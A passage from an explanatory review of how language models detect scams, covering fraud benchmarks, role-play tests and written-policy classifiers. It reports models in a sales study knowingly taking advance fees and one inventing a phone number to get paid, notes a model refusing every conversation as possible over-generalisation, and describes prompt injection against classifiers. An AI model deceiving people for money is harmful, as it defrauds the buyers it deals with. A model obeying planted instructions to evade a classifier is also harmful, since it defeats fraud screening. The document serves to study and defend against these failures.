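The uncertain messages account for nearly two-thirds of o1's mistakes. On the other 1,940 messages, it was right about 81% of the time. If o1 calls an ambiguous bank text a scam, the benchmark marks the answer wrong, even if a fraudster sent it. The micro-F1 of 0.641 therefore probably understates how well o1 spotted fraud, although it fairly reflects how rarely the model labeled messages as uncertain.

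A prompt can make a model answer "uncertain" more often without making it more accurate. In one prompt, Topcuoglu and colleagues asked each model to write the best argument that a message was a scam and the best argument that it was not, and to answer "uncertain" if the two were about equally convincing. Mistral 7B then labelled roughly 2,500 of the 2,742 messages uncertain. It caught 97% of the messages whose correct label was "uncertain", but its micro-F1 fell to 0.354. With the same instructions, Llama 3.1 70B improved from 0.610 to 0.632, while GPT-4o and o1 both got slightly worse.

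*Distinguishing Scams and Fraud with Ensemble Learning* (Chadalavada, Huang and Staddon, 2024) gives some idea of how models decide unclear cases. The study used GPT-4 and Google's Gemini to sort complaints to an American consumer regulator into scams, where somebody tricked the customer into paying, and other fraud, such as theft from an account. One customer wrote that someone had taken money from a company account, then spent most of the complaint on the bank's unhelpful response. Both models labelled the complaint a potential scam, and GPT-4's stated reasons included the poor customer service. In response to another complaint, GPT-4 described a credit-repair firm as reputable, although the regulator had fined it for illegal fees and deceptive advertising.

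Chadalavada and colleagues observe that the models relied on such secondary details "rather than declining to decide". But the prompt for the bank example offered the models only two answers, "Potential Scam" and "Not Scam", neither of which let them decline. The mistake about the credit-repair firm is more worrying for fraud detection, because fraudsters often choose official-sounding names.

### A list of twelve warning signs

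Another prompt in the benchmark began with twelve common signs of a scam, including unsolicited contact, pressure to act quickly, unusual forms of payment, romantic interest and poor spelling. The list is broader than a rule about one scheme, but it also puts general knowledge about fraud directly into the prompt.

| Model | Micro-F1 without list | Micro-F1 with list | Clean messages recognised without list | Clean messages recognised with list |
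|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.470 | 0.518 | 11.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.482 | 0.560 | 1.9% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.497 | 0.574 | 2.6% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.504 | 0.571 | 2.5% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.573 | 0.631 | 11.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.610 | 0.631 | 42.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.616 | 0.608 | 32.9% | 28.2% |
| o1 | 0.641 | 0.626 | 58.3% | 55.3% |

Giving the small Llama models a list of scam signs made them less likely to flag messages as scams. With the list, Llama 3.1 8B correctly cleared about 250 more honest messages and caught about 50 fewer scams. Perhaps the word "scam" alone set no clear limit on what to flag, whereas the list named signs that an ordinary message could lack.

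The list of twelve signs helped the weaker models most and slightly hurt the two strongest. Larger models may already know these signs and gain nothing from seeing them repeated, which would explain most of this pattern. But GPT-4 Turbo gained nearly six points from the list, even though it could surely have recited most of the signs if asked. GPT-4o likewise made little use of what it knew in the number game until the prompt spelled it out. Models seem able to know a sign without applying it unprompted, and the strongest ones may have got better at applying what they know.

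Some of the gain may also come from the new wording, because the prompt with the list told the model to act as an assistant and answer "honestly and correctly". The strongest models also had less room to improve, since many of the remaining errors involved uncertain messages. o1's fall from 0.641 to 0.626 amounts to about 40 messages, about 30 of them uncertain. A better experiment, which Topcuoglu and colleagues did not run, would ask each model to write its own list of signs, then test it with that list, with the researchers' list and with no list.

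### A rule that made models miss scams

Only one prompt in the benchmark contained an explicit rule. The researchers looked up the links in each message with ScamAdviser, a service that rates websites, and added its ratings to the prompt. They told the model to answer "scam" if ScamAdviser rated any link unsafe.

On a careful reading, this rule doesn't cover messages with safe links or no links, so the model should judge those as before. But GPT-4 Turbo caught 83% of the scams without the rule and 10.5% with it. GPT-4o fell from 88% to 49%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 96% to 63%. Of the seven models with consistent figures for this prompt, only Mistral 7B caught more scams with the rule.

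The models may have under-generalised by reading "if a link is unsafe" as "only if a link is unsafe", treating one sign of fraud as the definition of fraud. The verdicts may also have misled them, because a rating service may rate a fraudster's new website as safe until people complain. The benchmark cannot separate these explanations, since no prompt included the verdicts without the rule. Either way, adding correct advice about one kind of evidence can make a model worse at using other evidence. Prompt writers would do well to state that the rule is an example and that other messages may be scams too.

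### Labelled examples in the prompt

Topcuoglu and colleagues also tried placing one, five or ten labelled messages in the prompt. They chose the examples at random from the collection and repeated each set-up ten times. Ten examples raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 0.610 to 0.653, the highest for any prompt. More examples generally helped, although Llama 3.2 11B did best with one.

These examples came from all three labels, so they showed the model what the researchers meant by "clean" and "uncertain" as well as "scam". The model may have learned mainly where the researchers set the boundaries between labels. Nobody tested the case that matters most for extending a rule, in which every example shows one scheme and the new messages show others. The size principle predicts that a model given such examples would apply the rule too narrowly.

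Choosing examples to suit each message may work better than choosing them at random. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a system that searches a library of known scams, each with its warning signs marked, and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. This cut ChatGPT-4's false positive rate from 17.2% to 3.5%. As with the list of signs, the extra information about fraud helped the model avoid flagging honest messages. The test was preliminary and some of its messages were synthetic, so later tests may show a smaller improvement.

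### Messages from a new source

For the same benchmark, Topcuoglu and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model that Google introduced in 2018, on 400 messages of each label. It scored 0.59 on 300 other messages from the same collection. A security company then ran the fine-tuned BERT and the prompted Llama 3.1 70B on 59,991 samples of its own. BERT's score fell to 0.393, while Llama scored 0.596, slightly below its 0.610 on the public benchmark.

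The different mixes of labels complicate this comparison. BERT's test set had 100 messages of each label, but about 52% of the company's samples were scams, so always answering "scam" would have scored 0.518 on them. Average recall is a fairer measure because it weights the three labels equally. Random guessing would give an average recall of about 0.33.

| | Average recall on the benchmark | Average recall on the company's samples |
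|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 0.535 | 0.527 |

On this measure, BERT beat Llama on familiar messages and was level with o1, which had an average recall of 0.579. With only 300 test messages, BERT's figure could easily be off by five points. BERT lost its advantage on messages from other sources.

BERT may have learned the writing styles of its data sources as well as the signs of fraud. More than half of the scams in the collection came from Reddit, where a worried user often describes the message, and more than half of the clean messages came from Mechanical Turk. A classifier could score well by detecting the difference in style, but that would not help on a company's data. Llama had never trained on this collection, or at least not with these labels, so it had less opportunity to learn such shortcuts.

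This is good evidence that prompted models still work when messages come from a different source, but weaker evidence that they recognise new kinds of fraud, because the company's samples may contain much the same schemes as the public ones. A stricter test would keep a whole category of fraud out of training, as some later studies do. Llama's training data could also have included some of the scams. Reddit posts and search images are public, and fraudsters send the same text to thousands of people, so a message in a private collection may also be on the web.

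BERT is much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B and, unlike it, was fine-tuned, so it is unclear how much of BERT's failure comes from fine-tuning and how much from its limited background knowledge. The researchers also fine-tuned two models larger than BERT, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but did not run them on the company's data. On the 300 messages, these models scored only 0.543 and 0.553.

### Newer models

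Nobody seems to have published scores for the strongest models of 2026 on these 2,742 messages, so we have to judge progress since 2024 from other tests. The largest covers 175,430 scam conversations that people posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu, Butler and two co-authors, 2026) used them to test GPT-5, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout and a Mistral model without examples in the prompt. False positive rates went as high as 60.2%, while the models missed at most 18.8% of the scams. These are the worst figures in the test, and the best of the four models may have done far better. As in the older benchmark, there were many more false alarms than misses.

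The models did worst on scams that begin with a conversation, especially romance and wrong-number scams. A wrong-number scam might open with "Hi Anna, are we still on for Saturday?" and lead, weeks later, to a fake investment. The first text asks for nothing and contains no link, and honest people text wrong numbers every day. More knowledge of fraud wouldn't help a model identify that text as a scam, because there is no evidence yet. In Lu and Butler's data, reports of scams that start with a conversation roughly doubled each year, while reports of scams built around a link grew by 57% a year. Part of that growth may come from people reporting more.

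Scores also depend heavily on the test. GPT-4o labelled 61.6% of Topcuoglu and colleagues' messages correctly, but detected scam scenarios with 97% accuracy in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), a Korean project built on more than 185,000 scam cases. Gemini 2.0 was 87% accurate there and flagged 351 messages that were not scams. The Korean team's small fine-tuned models did better than the commercial ones on most of the project's tasks. This is consistent with BERT's good result on familiar messages, but it is not evidence that fine-tuned models would have the same advantage on unfamiliar ones.

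A new model's reported accuracy means little unless readers also know what legitimate messages it was tested on. Current evidence suggests that catching familiar scams is no longer the main difficulty for good models, but at least some models released in 2025 still flag too many legitimate messages.

### Playing the target

In all of these tests, researchers ask the model to judge whether a message is a scam. But people increasingly give models tasks, such as answering email or applying for jobs, without asking whether a particular message is honest. A model that would identify a scam if asked may go along with it while trying to complete the task.

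*Can LLMs be Scammed?* (Sehwag, Patel and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether language models fall for scams. The researchers based its 37 scenarios on news reports from late 2023 onwards, hoping to avoid anything in the models' training text. Each scenario put the model in the target's place. In one, a stranger on Craigslist offers two concert tickets for $1,200, payable through Cash App, and the model has to say whether it would buy them and why. GPT-3.5 agreed to 22% of the scams, GPT-4 to 9% and Llama 2 to 3%, though Llama 2 often gave no usable answer.

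The researchers then added a few sentences about who the target was. When the target had recently read about scams, no model accepted more than 3% of them. When the target was chosen to be especially vulnerable to the scam, such as someone desperate to surprise a partner with tickets, GPT-4's acceptance rate rose from 9% to 19%. Automated scores for how well its explanations mentioned warning signs also rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.80. These results at best suggest that GPT-4 noticed the danger and accepted more often anyway, because the increase is only from about three acceptances to seven out of 37 scenarios, GPT-4 itself did the scoring, and GPT-3.5 became *less* likely to accept in the same condition.

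### Fraud-R1

In *Fraud-R1*, a larger test from a few months later, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extracted fraudsters' methods and aims from 146 real fraud cases. They had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, use these to write 2,141 new messages, half in English and half in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote three follow-ups to each message, bringing the total to 8,564. The first follow-up adds details to make the story credible, the second adds a deadline, and the third appeals to the target's emotions.

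Fifteen models received the messages in two settings. In one, the model acted as a helpful assistant and advised a user about the message. In the other, a role-play, the prompt gave the model a persona based on the likely victims of that fraud and asked what it would do. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each reply. The tested model succeeded if it recognised and rejected the fraud, and failed if it went along with it. If it asked for more information, it received the next follow-up, and it failed if it was still undecided after the fourth message.

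| Category of fraud | GPT-4o as assistant | GPT-4o in role-play | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as assistant | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent services | 97.5% | 77.2% | 99.8% | 95.7% |
| Impersonation | 96.3% | 77.0% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Phishing | 74.2% | 56.6% | 95.3% | 69.7% |
| Fake job postings | 76.7% | 1.3% | 97.7% | 73.7% |
| Online relationships | 97.0% | 71.6% | 100% | 92.3% |

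Every model did worse overall in role-play than as an assistant. The gap was widest for fake jobs, where eleven of the fifteen models rejected fewer than 2% of the frauds. GPT-4o warned users about most of these postings as an assistant, but almost never turned one down when playing the job-seeker. A lack of background knowledge therefore doesn't explain its failure in role-play.

Whether this was a failure depends on what the role-play prompt asked for. If a prompt describes a likely victim and asks what that person would do, "apply for the job" may be an accurate answer, even from a model that can identify the scam. Yang and colleagues treat the answer as a sign of risk in models that act for people, which is a reasonable worry because developers do give such models personas. But a job-hunting assistant is normally instructed to protect its user's interests, whereas the benchmark tests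 models instructed to be the user, so its results are weaker evidence about such assistants.

Fraud-R1's scoring counts a cautious job-seeker as a victim if they keep asking questions but never quite accuse the employer. The test also contains no honest messages, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. Some of Claude's lead over GPT-4o could therefore come from greater suspicion. As Llama 3 8B's 98.5% illustrates, a high score on an all-fraud test does not prove good judgement.

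### Helping a model use what it knows

In *FraudShield*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four models on the Fraud-R1 messages and counted only the reply to the first message. GPT-4o-mini rejected 71% of the frauds as an assistant and 43% in role-play, and the other three models showed similar gaps. The models did poorly on fake job postings in both settings. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 3% of them as an assistant, although Yang and colleagues had found that it rejected 85% within four messages. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the model probably rejected most of the postings only after later messages added pressure.

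Xu and colleagues then tried general safety instructions, which developers use to stop models producing harmful text. One of these, written for Llama 2, made every model perform worse in both settings. GPT-4o-mini's rate as an assistant fell from 71% to 56%. The researchers think such instructions direct a model's attention to the safety of its own output and away from the fraudster's deception. A model that checks only its own words can judge a polite, helpful reply to a fraudster to be safe.

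Their own method works in two steps. The model first searches the message for phrases that show one of four tactics: pressure to hurry, suspicious information such as an odd web address, requests for sensitive data, and claims meant to establish trust. It gives a reason and a confidence score from 0 to 10 for each phrase, and a program discards phrases that score below 5. The model then sees the message again with the remaining phrases marked by tactic and the strongest reasons attached. With this method, GPT-4o-mini rejected 93% of the frauds as an assistant and 86% in role-play. For fake jobs in role-play, its rejection rate rose from under 1% to 72%.

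The four tactics appear in all five categories of fraud, so this is close to what a good general rule should do. A fake recruiter and a fake tax officer tell different stories, but both may demand personal data by tonight. The test can't measure how often the method would wrongly flag an honest employer who makes the same demand. To check for side effects, Xu and colleagues used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and accuracy hardly changed. But exam questions don't resemble scams, and genuine job offers with deadlines would have been a much harder test.

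### A free patio set

The models in Fraud-R1 are now old. The most recent evidence on how models act comes from *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), which had ten current models play both sides of an online sale. The seller offers free patio furniture but asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, the usual form of a scam in which the furniture never arrives. Each model held 120 conversations with itself, and the buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200.

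The payments are a poor measure of how gullible the models are, because Squire specified in the prompts what would persuade the buyers. The sellers' behaviour is more informative. In 472 conversations the seller's reasoning or messages showed that it recognised a possible scam, and in 133 of these it took the money anyway. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took the money in 65 of its 105 such conversations. In one case it reasoned that the arrangement seemed legitimate because "I do intend to deliver". Squire argues that models like this judge their own honesty and neglect the buyer's risk. Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation of why general safety instructions fail.

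Sonnet had a point, though, because the seller's instructions never say that the furniture is imaginary or that nobody will deliver it. They tell the seller to discourage collection and get the fee, which is suspicious, but an honest seller who planned to deliver the furniture could follow them too. The prompt therefore leaves open whether the sale would be fraud under the *Fraud Act 2006*. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused all 120 conversations and called the arrangement a set-up to take someone's money. It is hard to tell from the prompt alone whether Grok recognised a fraud or over-generalised from known frauds.

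One type of buyer would pay only a seller who could be traced, but the prompt gave the seller no telephone number. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, invented a number in 16 of its conversations with this buyer and received the money in all 16. That is a false statement made to get a payment, whether or not the seller intended to deliver the furniture. In 88 of its 113 conversations as the seller, Claude Opus 5.5 instead agreed to wait for payment until delivery, which protected the buyer without any accusation.

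Warnings did not always help either. Muse Spark, a model from Meta, often stepped out of the seller's role to tell the buyer that this was a common scam. In one conversation the buyer, also Muse Spark, treated the warning as a prompt injection, meaning text planted to override a model's instructions, and paid anyway. Developers train models to resist such text for good reasons, but a stranger's real warning looks much like it to a model instructed to complete a purchase.

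## Tests of models that apply a written policy

Companies that screen messages for fraud usually work from a written policy with definitions, criteria and examples, which is longer than the prompts in these tests. A policy classifier is a language model that reads such a policy along with a piece of content and labels the content as breaking the policy or not. It can apply a new policy as soon as it is written, provided it interprets the policy as the writer meant it.

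### How a policy classifier works

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of policy classifiers with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and never receive the policy behind the labels. When the policy changes, engineers using gpt-oss-safeguard only have to edit the written policy instead of retraining the classifier.

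A developer puts the policy in the model's instructions and the message to be judged in the user's input. The model then writes out its reasoning, comparing the message with the policy's definitions and criteria to work out which clause applies. Finally, it returns a label in the format the policy specifies, which can be a 0 or 1 alone, a label with a clause number, or a label with a clause number and a short explanation. The developer can read the reasoning to see how the model arrived at the label.

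OpenAI developed the method for an internal model called Safety Reasoner. It gave the model policies and content to label, and rewarded it when its labels matched those of human experts. OpenAI claims that reasoning helps these models generalise to newly written policies. It recommends the models for new kinds of harm and for cases where a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier, and both conditions apply to new fraud schemes.

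### A short policy applied to three messages

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. Suppose a job site wants to stop fake recruiters and writes the policy below. The policy, messages and labels are an illustration, not the result of a test.

> Instructions: Return 1 if the message breaks this policy and 0 if it does not, with the number of the clause that applies.
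>
> Definition: A "fee" is money that an applicant pays to an employer or its agent.
>
> Breaks the policy: J1. The sender asks an applicant to pay a fee to get a job or an interview.
>
> Allowed: J2. The sender mentions a cost that the applicant will pay to an independent body.
>
> Examples: "Pay us £30 to hold your interview slot" (1, J1). "A taxi licence from the council costs £70" (0, J2).

The policy doesn't mention background checks, but it covers this message: "You've got the job! Send our office £45 for a background check and you can start on Monday." The money is a fee because it would go to the employer, and the applicant has to pay it to get the job. The model returns 1 and J1.

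Another fake recruiter writes, "We'll post you a cheque for £1,900 for your home office. Bank it, keep £300 and send the rest to our equipment supplier." The cheque is worthless, but the bank may take days to discover this, and by then the applicant has sent £1,600 of his own money to the fraudster. Anyone who knows why the site wrote the policy would label the message 1, even though a literal reading gives 0 because nobody has asked him to pay for a job. The model must also give a clause number, and no clause fits, so to flag the message it has to read J1 more broadly than it is worded.

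The third message is legitimate: "You'll need a food hygiene certificate before your first shift. The council's online course costs £12." The new employee again has to pay before starting, but the money goes to the council, so J2 applies and the label is 0. Without J2, a model might easily flag this message. Even with J2, it has to rely on the sender's claim that the council runs the course.

The site could add the cheque as an example, but that might catch only other cheques. It could also add a general clause: "J3. The sender uses any other deception to obtain an applicant's money or personal data." Section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006* does the same for English law. The clause would probably produce more false alarms, because the model would have to decide what counts as deception without further guidance.

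### How often gpt-oss-safeguard is right

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy.

| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
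| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the larger base model | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, the smaller base model | 32.1% |

The scores look low partly because the scoring is strict. If there were ten policies and mistakes on each were independent, a model would need to get about 93% of the individual labels right to score 46%. With five policies, it would need about 86%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were or what they covered, so outsiders can't tell whether any concerned fraud.

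Training on policy labelling raised the larger model's score by almost 14 points over its base model. The smaller one also scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking, a general model that OpenAI implies is much bigger. Training therefore seems able to improve how well a model follows a policy separately from its general ability. Some of the gain may be specific to OpenAI's own labelling, because OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner on expert judgments and tested these models on its internal labels. The advantage was smaller on public data. On a moderation dataset from 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had an F1 of 0.829 and gpt-5-thinking had 0.798, but on ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking was slightly ahead, with 0.810 against 0.793.

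OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. A company is likely to have that many examples only for familiar schemes. Policy classifiers are slow and take a lot of compute, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to select which content to send to the larger model.

A less obvious weakness is that the fraudster writes part of the model's input. In one test, OpenAI measured how often models resisted a user's attempt to make them say "access granted" against their instructions. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51% of the time and its base model 64%, while the larger version resisted 73% of the time and its base model 78%. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, for which the safeguard models are not intended. But a policy classifier also receives a scam message as user input, and the message could include a line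 telling any automatic reader to return 0.

### Length, borderline examples and extra policies

According to OpenAI's guide, the best length for a policy is probably 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words. Policies of about 10,000 tokens also give reasonable results, but a very long policy may confuse the model and a very short one lacks detail. OpenAI bases this advice on "early testing" and publishes no figures for it.

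The guide recommends four to six short examples close to the policy's boundary, some that break it and some that don't. The food hygiene message, for instance, would teach a model more about the job site's policy than an ordinary interview invitation, because it shows that an applicant may have to pay for something without anyone breaking the rules.

OpenAI also advises policy writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", which can cause false positives, and to send ambiguous cases to a human reviewer. If two clauses conflict, the policy should make clear which one takes precedence. For example, if the recruiter offered to collect the council's £12 and pass it on, the applicant would be paying the employer's agent a fee that an independent body charges, and both J1 and J2 would seem to apply.

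A single prompt can hold several policies, but OpenAI has found that each addition leads to "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". It suggests shortening each policy to 300 to 600 tokens, with one or two examples of content that violates the policy and one or two of content that doesn't. A company that adds a policy for every new fraud scheme can therefore expect the old ones to work less well. One general policy avoids this loss of accuracy but leaves more for the model to interpret.

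### Policies from outside the training data

Several academic teams have tested whether models can apply policies they did not train on. Their main results cover general harms such as violence and hate speech, with no separate score for fraud. Most of their data consists of requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, whereas a fraud detector has to judge messages from strangers. The tests are therefore evidence of how well models apply policies in general, but only indirect evidence of how well they apply fraud policies.

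*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on 167 policies from 19 lists. Each training prompt included a sample of policies from one list, always including the one that applied, so the model could not succeed by memorising a fixed list. An answer earned a reward for the right verdict (safe or unsafe) and for naming the right category of harm, but nothing if its format was wrong. The team then tested the models on four datasets with unfamiliar policies, and the table gives the average accuracy.

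| Model | Verdict correct | Category correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a general model | 93% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B after training with a fixed list of policies | 92% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B after GSPR training | 93% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89% | 71% |

The verdicts hardly changed. Qwen3-8B could already recognize harmful requests well enough to often get the verdict right while relying little on the policy. Naming the category is a better test of policy reading, and training with a fixed list greatly reduced accuracy on that task. Some of the drop may come from a prompt format that did not suit the test. But when Li and colleagues kept the same rewards, varied the policies and asked for a category, accuracy was 72%. Variety in training seems to matter here, as it did for Gibson and colleagues' small networks.

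The best model detected 97% of the harmful requests in one dataset, HEx-PHI, but named the right category for only 58% of them. HEx-PHI, like Fraud-R1, contains no harmless cases, so the detection rate doesn't account for false alarms. Category scores may also depend on the habits of whoever labelled the data. On four datasets with policies that GSPR had trained on, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra named the right category 54% of the time, compared with 75% for the older GPT-5. That gap is probably too large to be explained only by the newer model knowing less about harm.

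The system in *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) applies a written policy without any model training. It first searches the policy documents for relevant passages. One copy of a language model then generates arguments that the content breaks the policy, and another generates arguments in the content's defense. After two rounds, a third copy scores the breach of the rules and the practical danger from 1 to 3 each, and a total of 5 or 6 means "unsafe". The user can change the policy just by swapping the documents.

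The researchers replaced CourtGuard's safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and tested it on 100 edits, half of them vandalism. CourtGuard labelled 90% correctly, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, while the base model gpt-oss-20b got 86%. A difference of four edits could easily be chance. Wikipedia's rules are public and much discussed, so they were probably in the models' pre-training data. In another test, a legal expert agreed with CourtGuard on 31 of 33 privacy and copyright cases (93.9%). The expert reviewed CourtGuard's reasoning and verdicts, which makes agreement more likely than if the expert had judged the cases independently.

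Adding a second policy document raised CourtGuard's accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.7%, with gpt-oss-20b as the underlying model. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's warning about extra policies, because the model reads only the passages that CourtGuard retrieves as most relevant to each case.

### When no supplied policy fits

GSPR and CourtGuard both received the new policy before they had to apply it. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to the cheque message by using policies against some harms to detect others.

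PolicyMem converts each policy into a set of directions in a 256-dimensional space, and each exchange with a chatbot into a vector of length 1 in the same space. The exchange's score for a policy is the squared length of the vector's projection onto the space spanned by the policy's directions. The score ranges from 0, when the vector is perpendicular to all of those directions, to 1, when it lies entirely within the space they span. An exchange's overall score is its highest score for any policy.

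The researchers judged these scores by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, counting ties as half:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (harmful cases × safe cases)

Suppose two frauds score 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest messages score 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of one fraud and one honest message, only the pair scoring 0.6 and 0.7 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike precision, AUROC doesn't change with the share of fraud in the data. But it doesn't show where to set the threshold for flagging a message, and Bei and colleagues caution that one threshold may not suit every dataset.

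PolicyMem had a mean AUROC of 0.958 with all 77 policies, which came from five lists, or taxonomies. The team then trained new versions that each lacked one taxonomy and tested each version on the missing taxonomy's data. The mean fell only to 0.930, meaning the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 4.2% to 7.0%.

That is impressive, but the lists are all about harmful content and probably overlap a lot. A version without one list's policy on violence may still have had a similar one from another list. The equivalent for fraud would be to remove every policy on fake investments, keep those on impersonation and fake jobs, and then test the model on fake investments.

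In another test, Bei and colleagues gave a trained version of PolicyMem the descriptions of one list's policies, but no labelled examples. Detection reached 92% of the level of a system trained on everything. PolicyMem was much worse at identifying which of the new policies applied until the researchers supplied 50 labelled examples for each. Much of the 92% may have come from the older policies, since the held-out versions did well without any new descriptions.

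### Rules for scam calls that keep changing

*Detecting Continuously Evolving Scam Calls under Limited Annotation* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses transcripts of Chinese-language calls from a large recruitment platform, collected in two periods. In one type of scam, the caller offers an exciting new career and then sells the victim a training course. The trick stayed the same across both periods, but the career changed from, often, software testing to selling goods through live video.

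A classifier trained on the earlier calls may learn that the word "software" indicates a scam. A BERT model fine-tuned on those calls had an F1 of 0.927 on calls from the same period and less than 0.01 on later ones. The best of three methods designed to help classifiers adapt to new data reached only 0.078.

Ma and colleagues instead had experts describe the tricks in rules. One rule covers callers who boast of having many vacancies but never describe a job. The team also wrote rules for normal calls, for example that the caller gives a detailed address, and had a language model add typical phrases to each rule. The system then works in stages:

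1. A small model checks whether a call is even loosely related to each of the five known types of scam. Unrelated calls go no further.
2. A large model compares the remaining calls with the scam rule for that type.
3. If a call looks fraudulent, the large model checks it against the normal-call rules and may change its mind.
4. The model gives a final yes or no.

The table shows how one large model, Qwen-long, did on the later calls with different prompts. All the prompts included labelled examples from the earlier period.

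| Prompt | F1 on later calls |
|---|---|
| Examples only (four styles of prompt) | 0.100–0.127 |
| Examples and all rules in one prompt (four styles) | 0.180–0.264 |
| Staged system without the normal-call check | 0.384 |
| Full staged system | 0.466 |

Adding the rules roughly doubled the scores, and applying the rules in stages raised the scores further. Two other large models reached 0.475 and 0.476 with the full system, and no model scored above 0.146 with examples alone. The comparison is fair only if the experts wrote the rules without drawing on the later calls.

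The full system caught about 71% of the scams, but its precision was only about 0.35, so nearly two out of three flagged calls were honest. Fraudsters could also easily exploit some of the normal-call rules, for example by reciting an address as a genuine recruiter would.

Both periods contain the same five types of scam, so the test covers new stories for known schemes. A new type appears only in a single worked case. The researchers gave a model one example of fraudulent advertising, a sales call for a product that supposedly prevents cancer. The model then had to judge a call urging the listener to claim a free medical benefit within the hour. With only the example, it interpreted the scam as exaggerated claims about products and did not flag the call. With a rule about fake advertising that gets people to buy something or take part in an event, it flagged the call. The size principle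 predicts such a narrow interpretation from one narrow example. The rule described the new call, so the model did not have to extend it very far.

Ma and colleagues also provide some evidence that combining policies makes a model miss more scams. The small model passed on 92% of the real scams to the next stage when it considered each type of scam separately, but only 67% when it considered all five at once. It also became stricter overall, passing on 8% of all calls instead of 24%, so confusion between types doesn't explain the whole drop.

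### The wording of a rule and its purpose

A policy classifier can apply the words of a policy or try to serve its purpose. Both approaches give the same label on most messages, so a high accuracy score is compatible with either. To tell them apart, researchers need messages that the two approaches would label differently. The cheque is one example, since it falls outside the words of the job site's policy but within its purpose. Another is the honest request for import VAT, which matched the words of the parcel rule but not its purpose. A good experiment would run many such messages through the same policy, with and without a sentence explaining what the policy is for. None of the tests above made this comparison, so they give only weak evidence about which approach a classifier follows.

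Suleymanov and colleagues point out that a model that follows a policy to the letter is only as good as the policy, and that a badly drafted one could lead to automatic censorship. In one of their examples, however, CourtGuard seems to go beyond the letter of the policy. Someone had added to a Wikipedia page that the pawn is "the weak person in a game of chess", and CourtGuard labelled this vandalism because the sentence was redundant and unsourced. A clumsy but well-meaning newcomer could also have written it, and the researchers describe the policy as separating vandalism from good-faith edits. Fraud policies raise the same difficulty, because a careless or disorganised sender can write a message that looks like a known scam.

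A model may also rely on something other than the policy in its prompt. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can include invented material that does not reflect the policy it is supposed to interpret. A model might flag the cheque message because its training text described cheque scams, whatever the policy contained. The job site would want that message flagged, but a model might also wrongly flag employers who charge for training on a site that deliberately allows it, because such charges are often fraudulent elsewhere.

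Policy writers can let a model consider the purpose of a rule while still limiting its discretion. Li and colleagues added a category called "others" to some of their training prompts to encourage the model to look beyond the listed policies. An "others" label would suit the cheque message better than J1, and the job site could send everything with that label to a human reviewer. The site would then learn about new schemes and could write clauses for them.

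Models may also change their answers when only the presentation of a policy changes. Bei and colleagues shuffled a list of policies and asked a small model which one a harmful exchange broke. Its first choice changed in 28.3% of cases, but in only 5.5% when it considered each policy separately. The changes affected which policy the model named, and not necessarily whether it judged the exchange harmful. Rewording had much less effect in the scam-call study. Ma and colleagues replaced the short names of their scam types with names written by another person or a language model, and F1 stayed between 0.453 and 0.466. Those names mainly help to select calls for closer inspection, so the result doesn't extend to the rules. The phrasing of a rule may matter more, as it possibly did with the ScamAdviser prompt.

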